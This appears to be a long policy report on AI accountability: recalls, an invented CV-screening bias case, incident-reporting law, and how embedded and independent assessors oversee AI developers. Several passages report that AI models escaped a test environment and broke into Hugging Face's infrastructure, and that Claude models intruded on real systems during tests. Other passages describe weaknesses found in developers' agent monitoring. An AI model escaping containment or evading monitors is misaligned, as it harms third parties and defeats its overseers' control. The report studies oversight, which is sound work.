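A recall works if the provider controls the running system or can reach every copy. Waymo could do both with its 3,067 vehicles. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again. They can also copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards and publish the result under another name. The developer may not know who has copies and cannot switch them off. A licence may entitle the developer to demand deletion, but only from people it can identify, and those who intend to misuse the model are the least likely to comply.

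The developer can still take the file off its own site, ask other sites to do the same, publish a corrected version, and warn companies that have built products on the old one. These steps help users who want a safer model but do little against deliberate misuse.

Downloaded weights make it easier to revert to an earlier version. If the provider of the CV-screening tool keeps its own copy of an open-weight model, no supplier can retire the version it needs.

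### The fall from 0.90 to 0.76

In the invented example, the gap between women and men remains when the employer compares them within each kind of job. The employer's records show that the gap came from the tool's ranking. The tool's top-ten lists for that month's 60 vacancies had 340 men and 260 women on them. Recruiters invited only people from those lists, and they invited the same share of the listed men and women, 88%.

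The employer can hide the rankings, have recruiters read every CV, and reconsider women who were ranked low for jobs that are still open. But it can't see why the ranking changed or whether other employers have the same problem.

The provider's records show that, shortly before the fall, an update made the system give more weight to unbroken employment. The provider runs the month's 2,000 applications through saved copies of both versions. Women get 285 of the 600 places under the old version, a ratio of 0.90, and 260 under the new one, a ratio of 0.76. Because the applications are the same, a change in the applicants cannot explain the difference. The update therefore reduced the number of places for women at this employer by 25. The earlier figure of 42 lost interviews was higher partly because recruiters had invited fewer people overall that month.

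The provider can revert within an hour, but the update also repaired a fault that lost part of the work history from one CV in 1,000. Reverting would bring the fault back, affecting about 600 applications a month. If the update affects women everywhere as it did at this employer, keeping it would mean they lose about 7,500 top-ten places a month. The provider reverts the same day and has staff look for missing work history. A week later it releases a version that keeps the repair without the new weighting.

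Neither the employer nor the provider could have done this alone. The employer had to give the provider its counts by sex, job type and selection stage, the dates, and the instructions its recruiters had typed. It also had to mention that it had hidden the rankings, because hiding them would affect later data. The provider has to tell the employer which version ranked which applicants and what to do about rankings already used, and warn the other 399 employers, who may not have noticed anything.

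The comparison also identifies the applicants who lost a place. The employer can invite them to interview if the vacancy is still open, or for the next similar job if it is not.

Running the same applications through the repaired version gives a first check within hours, but evidence from real invitations takes longer. At this employer, the impact ratio would have to stay at 0.90 for about six months before its 95% interval lay above the plan's threshold of 0.85. Data from several employers would shorten the wait. The provider also revises its assessment to include calculating the impact ratio before every release, because it had tested the update for accuracy but not for its effect on women and men.

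### Who must report, and how soon

Recent laws also require some incidents to be reported to a public authority. In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gives the main deadlines as 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act.

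In the AI Act, "serious incident" covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days after becoming aware of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
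| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Developer of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
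| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will later require annual audits. A developer should check the Illinois reporting deadline separately, since the deadlines in California and New York already differ. None of the three state laws would normally apply to the CV-screening tool, because its provider does not develop the kind of model they cover.

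With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office receives the report when the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The office also receives reports about AI in the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The provider in the example built on another company's model, so it would report to the national authorities.

It is debatable whether the fall to 0.76 is a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. But it counts breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, and ranking candidates lower is not quite the same as excluding them. One employer's figures might not be enough, but if the update had the same effect at hundreds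 of employers, the provider would find it hard to justify not reporting it.

If women lost places in three EU countries at once, the case might also be a "widespread infringement", which the provider must report within two days. However, a widespread infringement must harm people's collective interests. The European Commission gives environmental protection, public health and the working of democratic institutions as examples of these interests. A provider in doubt can send an incomplete report within the two days.

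The duty to report also affects how the provider repairs the system. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates and changed settings among the alterations to consider, so reverting to an earlier version could fall under this rule. The provider should keep an exact copy of the faulty version and notify the authority just before it reverts. The rule does not require it to wait for permission.

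The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If it finds that the tool breaks the Act's rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. Under the draft guidance, if the provider does not answer the employer within 24 hours, the provider's duties fall on the employer.

### Whether Article 73 already applies

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply, for the same reason as with Article 72. The Omnibus postponed only part of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, so on its wording alone Article 73 already applies. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a recruitment tool as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

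*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for some of those products, as it does for monitoring. The later dates fit the Act as a whole better, because a duty that depends on a classification can hardly apply before the classification does. The deployer's duty to report is itself in a postponed section.

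The exemption for tools already on the market may cover Article 73 too, but the provider and the employers could still agree by contract to report serious incidents to each other.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, so the 24-hour deadline for deployers and the recruitment example could still change.

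### Early reports and accurate reports

An early report can protect people while the harm is still happening, and the authority can compare it sooner with reports from other companies. But early reports are more often wrong. A false alarm can damage a sound product, and too many false alarms can make serious cases harder to notice. The European Commission gives the risk of missing serious cases as a reason for requiring companies to report only serious incidents.

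Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause, without waiting for proof. It must report by the final deadline even if it is still investigating, but it may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services require a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

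A first report can be short. In the example, the provider could name the tool and its version, give the two ratios and the date of the update, and say that it has reverted the update but does not yet know how many employers the problem affects. The provider should mark which statements are confirmed and which are guesses, so that a later correction does not look like an attempt to hide something.

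### Why organisations stay silent

Reporting has immediate disadvantages for the organisation that does it. The provider may lose customers, the employer may face discrimination claims, and the engineer who wrote the update may fear for their job. The benefits go mostly to applicants and to other companies. In New York, the fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A lost contract could easily cost more than the fine.

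Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident can also discourage it from looking. An employer that never calculates an impact ratio will not discover that it has something to report. Article 72 reduces this incentive by requiring providers to collect data, but a provider that looks harder than its rivals will still find more faults and may seem to have the worse product.

Companies sometimes report serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. OpenAI also had a practical reason to disclose the intrusion,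 since Hugging Face could have discovered and published it. That reason doesn't apply when the person affected has no way of finding out, such as a woman whose CV drops from eighth place to fourteenth.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The questions suggest that the companies' reports had not given regulators complete information. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, politicians and researchers, who object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

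Some of the risks people take by reporting can be reduced. According to act legal, the Commission states that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Within a company, managers can assure staff that they will not suffer for reporting their own mistakes. The provider of the CV-screening tool can also follow up with employers that report nothing. If an employer has put 50,000 applications through the tool without reporting a problem, the provider should call to find out whether anyone there is checking.

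## Who should do the assessing

An organisation that reports no problems may have none, or it may have nobody with both the skill and the freedom to find them. Seven kinds of assessor could look for problems, and each sees different evidence.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own staff | Nearly everything inside the company, little about what happens to people afterwards | Low, because they built the system | High on the system, often low on the deployer's work | Low | High, if managers agree |
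| Separate internal team | The same, if colleagues cooperate | Moderate: a different manager but the same employer | High, if the company hires specialists | Moderate | Depends on whether it can stop a release |
| Deployer | Results for its own applicants, patients or customers | Moderate: it did not build the system but chose it | High on its own work, usually low on AI | Low for simple counts, high for a full study | Can stop its own use |
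| Hired auditor | What the contract allows | Moderate, and lower if the company chooses and pays | High within a speciality | High | Little beyond publishing |
| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, documents and staff, within agreed limits | Moderate, and at risk from long contact | High, but few people qualify | High | Can publish and raise concerns with the board |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | High | Varies, and AI specialists are scarce | Falls on the public | High: it can order a repair or a recall |
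| Users and affected groups | Their own experience | High | High on their own lives, low on the system | Low for the company | Little, except through complaints, courts and the press |

### What each assessor does well, and how each tends to fail

The provider's own staff can search far more evidence than an outsider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, and no others as serious.

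But Anthropic's earlier search had missed one of those four incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Staff had overlooked another set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. They noticed those tests in August, while gathering transcripts for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Insiders tend to search where they expect to find something, and preparing evidence for someone else can make them look elsewhere.

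Insiders may also accept weak evidence for a conclusion that suits them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. OpenAI says one reason to bring in outside assessors is to protect against "self-confirmation".

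A separate internal team has most of the developers' access but doesn't have to judge its own work. In the invented example, such a team at the provider could have compared the rankings of women and men before the update went out. But managers can overrule such a team, as OpenAI's managers did when experienced staff thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o seemed slightly off.

Deployers can compare a system's outputs with what happened to people, as the University of Michigan did with the Epic Sepsis Model. But few deployers have a research team, and most rely on the provider's figures.

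A hired auditor can apply the same criteria to several companies and show which of them falls short. When an audit fails, it is usually because its scope was too narrow, even though its findings were sound. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, for example, covered the company's procedures and could not guarantee that a remote agent would answer correctly.

Regulators are the only assessors that can demand documents and order repairs, but they often start late, as NHTSA did with Waymo. A regulator that waits for complaints, as New York City's did with hiring software, will miss harms that people cannot see.

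Users and affected groups notice harms that nobody thought to measure, as disabled people did when they reviewed AI-generated images. But they cannot see the system's inner workings or other people's results.

### Why one assessor is not enough

In the invented example, the employer and the provider had to combine their records to trace the fall in the impact ratio to an update. Both had reasons to stay silent about it, so an outsider should take part in the assessment too.

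A yearly audit would have included the impact ratio. But if the update came out a month after an audit, women would have lost about 82,500 top-ten places before the next one, at 7,500 a month for 11 months. A regulator would have heard of the problem only if someone reported it.

### The first embedded assessments

Developers of the most advanced (*frontier*) models keep much of the relevant evidence in-house. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

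*Embedded assessment* is meant to close this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, on its computers, which also makes leaks less likely than if the developer sent them the same material over the internet. Attackers also target outside assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

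In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, and METR described one as very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

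In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face intrusion. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled the data and request fuller transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The two organisations later returned for three weeks to test OpenAI's monitoring, again with one employee each. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

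These visits were short and narrow in scope. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require certain sensitive information to be removed. Earlier reviews gave Anthropic more control. It had the right to veto the whole text of METR's review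 of misalignment risk, which was agreed before the announcement and published five days after it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Each has a different subject.

| Organisation | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
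| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
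| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and correct faults | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce can use several OpenAI models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

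OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can state whether the removals affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee if OpenAI does not resolve them.

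Apollo Research has similar rights to explain its limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they could also stop Apollo from publishing a concealed problem when an employee is the only source.

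Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme, saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

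Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps a developer debug its training is partly checking its own work when it later assesses the trained model.

### What private access changed

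In its review of 20 October, METR tested Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the employee-like access that the company had just announced (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing from their review.

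Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

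Both parties rated the risk as low, so METR's verdict alone does not show what difference private access made. The reasons for the rating matter for the next model. If the risk is low because monitoring is good, a more capable model may still be safe under the same monitoring. If it is low because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens with every improvement, and an assessor should set a trigger based on capability.

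A second review followed on 5 November and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster development leaves less time to find faults. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

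Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration in its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public figure was accurate for the central estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

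Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the basis of the redactions. In a reply on 4 December, Pip White, head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the missing material, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

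An assessor can reduce the problem by judging the redactions. In March, METR (2026) compared Anthropic's redacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with the full text, using criteria it published. This gives readers a second opinion on whether Anthropic hid anything important, though they still have to trust METR. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, unless the text notes otherwise, nothing the companies withheld was important to its conclusions.

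Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that auditors normally check claims by accepted methods, and that no settled methods exist for the risk of losing control of AI. She worries that talk of auditing is premature and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose evidence is hidden. This is a good reason to publish more evidence, but some of it would help attackers or competitors. An assessor with private access is still useful for evidence that can't be published, provided nobody treats the resulting judgement as a certificate.

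### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" can refer to very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves.

| Level | How the auditor works | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
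| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own report, so it is closer to the first level than the second. The 11-week assessment had the deeper access of the second level but covered one question rather than the whole company. Neither could have ruled out deliberate deception. The levels describe only how an auditor reached a conclusion, so an AAL-2 audit can conclude that a company is dangerous, and a company that has never been audited may be safe.

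Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Assessors would periodically conduct deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would monitor what changes from day to day.

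From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it is complying with one section of the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. That section requires developers, among other things, to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had met the legal requirements without deciding whether its risks were acceptable. Unlike voluntary arrangements, the law makes scrutiny regular, but the developer still hires the auditor.

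### Whether closeness or payment corrupts the assessor

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares premises with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, because accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

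METR's published record is some evidence against outright capture. METR criticised Anthropic's February report, doubted the company's monitoring in October and disclosed in November how much evidence the company had removed. But in both of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low. It has not yet told a host company that a profitable model is too dangerous to use, and nobody knows how either side would behave in that situation.

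Banking has dealt with the problem for much longer. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar one-year rule applies to senior auditors taking senior financial posts at a client. Lawmakers evidently thought that the hope of a job could make an inspector more lenient. We can't tell from the rules how often that happens, and they don't cover examiners who are friends with bank staff or have come to see things as the bank does.

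The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives the countries it inspects some influence over the process. A country approves each inspector, may send its own people to accompany them, and can limit routine inspections to agreed points. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is therefore not unusual in itself. But an approval right meant to protect secrets can also be used to keep out critics, so the developer should give reasons for each refusal and the assessor should be free to publish them.

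Both kinds of inspector have access under laws or international agreements, whereas METR and Transluce have it by invitation. Relying on an invitation seems a more serious weakness than closeness. A bank examiner who writes a harsh report will still have access next year, but an embedded assessor can't be sure of that and may soften a report without being asked. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes. These might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but they would also let it suppress the findings the public most needs.

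Moving assessors often would keep them from getting too close to the developer, but they would know less about its systems. METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to find the weakness in March, and that knowledge takes time to acquire. A team of six could replace two members each year, so that nobody stays longer than three years and four people always know the systems.

Payment is a separate problem, because an auditor who depends on one client's fees can lose them by reporting an unfavorable result. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week assessment, although it used free computing from the company. It had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

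Some assessors need funding other than donations. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The field badly needs trained people, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when they are confident in the technology. The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

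Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose all financial relationships, that people observe a waiting period before moving between companies and auditors in either direction, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. Charnock and colleagues, who concentrate on what happens inside the company, want assessors to receive whatever they request unless the developer gives a specific reason not to provide it. They also want assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to state whether redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board, and to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

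These safeguards work better together than alone. A waiting period does little if the developer can end the assessment at will, and assessors gain little from a right to publish when the developer controls all the evidence.

### Dividing the work

The amount of outside checking should depend on how much harm a system can do and how many people it reaches. One reasonable division is as follows.

| Kind of system | Routine assessment | Independent check | Who can stop it |
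|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used by one small employer | The employer keeps counts and complaints, and the provider tests the tool | An auditor shared with other employers | The employer |
| Tool sold to many employers | A separate team at the provider, using employers' counts | A yearly audit, with extra checks after major updates, and tests by volunteers from affected groups | The provider everywhere, each employer in its own organisation, and the regulator |
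| System whose errors can kill, such as a sepsis alert | Provider and deployer together, continuously | Outside researchers, using the deployer's own records, before it relies on the system | Either organisation at once, and the regulator |
| Frontier model | The developer's safety and security teams | Embedded assessors from more than one organisation, plus a yearly audit | The developer, and a regulator with access to the unredacted findings |

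In the invented example, an independent audit of the CV-screening tool costs $80,000. A shop that hires 20 people a year won't pay that, but split among 400 employers it comes to $200 each, which the provider adds to its licence fee. A committee of employers chooses the auditor, who serves for three years at a fixed price, so the provider can no longer replace an auditor who finds a fault.

The employers also have a reason to prefer a favourable result, since a bad one could lead to discrimination claims against them. The committee therefore includes two members from organisations that represent job applicants, and the contract requires the auditor to publish a summary whatever the outcome. The auditor also tests any update that changes how the tool weighs a CV, within two weeks of its release. If an update were causing women to lose 7,500 places a month, the two-week limit would keep the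 loss to about 3,500.

Frontier models need the most costly arrangement, and few organisations can carry it out. METR took part in the assessments at Anthropic in March and August and in all of those at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If one small group examines every leading developer, a weakness its methods miss at the first company will probably go unnoticed at the others. For the most serious risks, a second organisation should examine the same evidence and reach its conclusion before reading the first one's report.

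## What happened when New York City required yearly audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, the world's first law requiring independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers have to publish the results, so researchers have been able to study what the audits contain. State auditors have also examined how well the city enforced the law.

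### What the law requires, and of whom

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then calculates the impact ratios. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts those who scored above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

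The law makes employers, not the companies that build the tools, responsible for the audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, rules out auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the department does not approve auditors and has set no requirements for test data. The law also does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

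Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, meaning the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In the invented example, two of the 400 employers that use the CV-screening tool hire in New York. One invites only people in the tool's top ten, so it needs an audit. The other says its recruiters give more weight to experience than to the ranking, so it needs none. If those recruiters never open the low-ranked CVs, the ranking determines who gets an interview there too, but applicants can't find that out.

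### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits in the autumn of 2023 the way a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because they could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was outside the law, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. Of 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but chose not to for jobs in New York, so the law had changed at least one company's behaviour. Most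 employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent shops or warehouses.

The published results were also surprisingly good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. An employer could reasonably fear that a bad ratio would help someone sue for discrimination, which could cost far more than the fine. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad audits, but anyone who judges hiring tools by the published audits should allow for that possibility.

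### What 116 published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. The city keeps no central collection of them, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

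Some audits disappeared during the study because employers or auditors replaced them with new ones at the same web address. The researchers saved copies but lost one report they had not preserved properly. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as before. Reports often did not indicate whether the tool had changed, so when a ratio rose or fell between two years, a reader could not tell whether the cause was a new version of the tool or a different set of applicants.

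Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores will usually make large groups look about equal, even if the tool treats real applicants unequally. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

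Even so, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

### Applicants whose sex nobody recorded

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was known for. This can matter a lot. In the invented example, one of the New York employers knows the sex of 800 of its 1,000 applicants.

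| Applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex known | 102 of 400 (25.5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.85 |
| Sex unknown to the employer | 15 of 100 (15%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.43 |
| Everyone | 117 of 500 (23.4%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | 0.75 |

The employer can see only the first row, so it publishes a ratio of 0.85. The true figure is about 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. But suppose the tool had selected 35 of the 100 unrecorded women and 15 of the men. The overall selection rates would then be almost equal, at 27.4% for women and 27% for men. The employer's records would be the same in both cases, with 50 of the 200 people of unknown sex selected.

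The published summary must include the number of applicants whose demographic data is missing, but it doesn't have to include how many of them the tool selected. The auditor can't guess applicants' sex from their first names, because the department does not allow inferred data in these audits. A careful auditor would publish the range of ratios possible given the missing answers. The employer could also ask applicants again and explain that recruiters will not see their answers.

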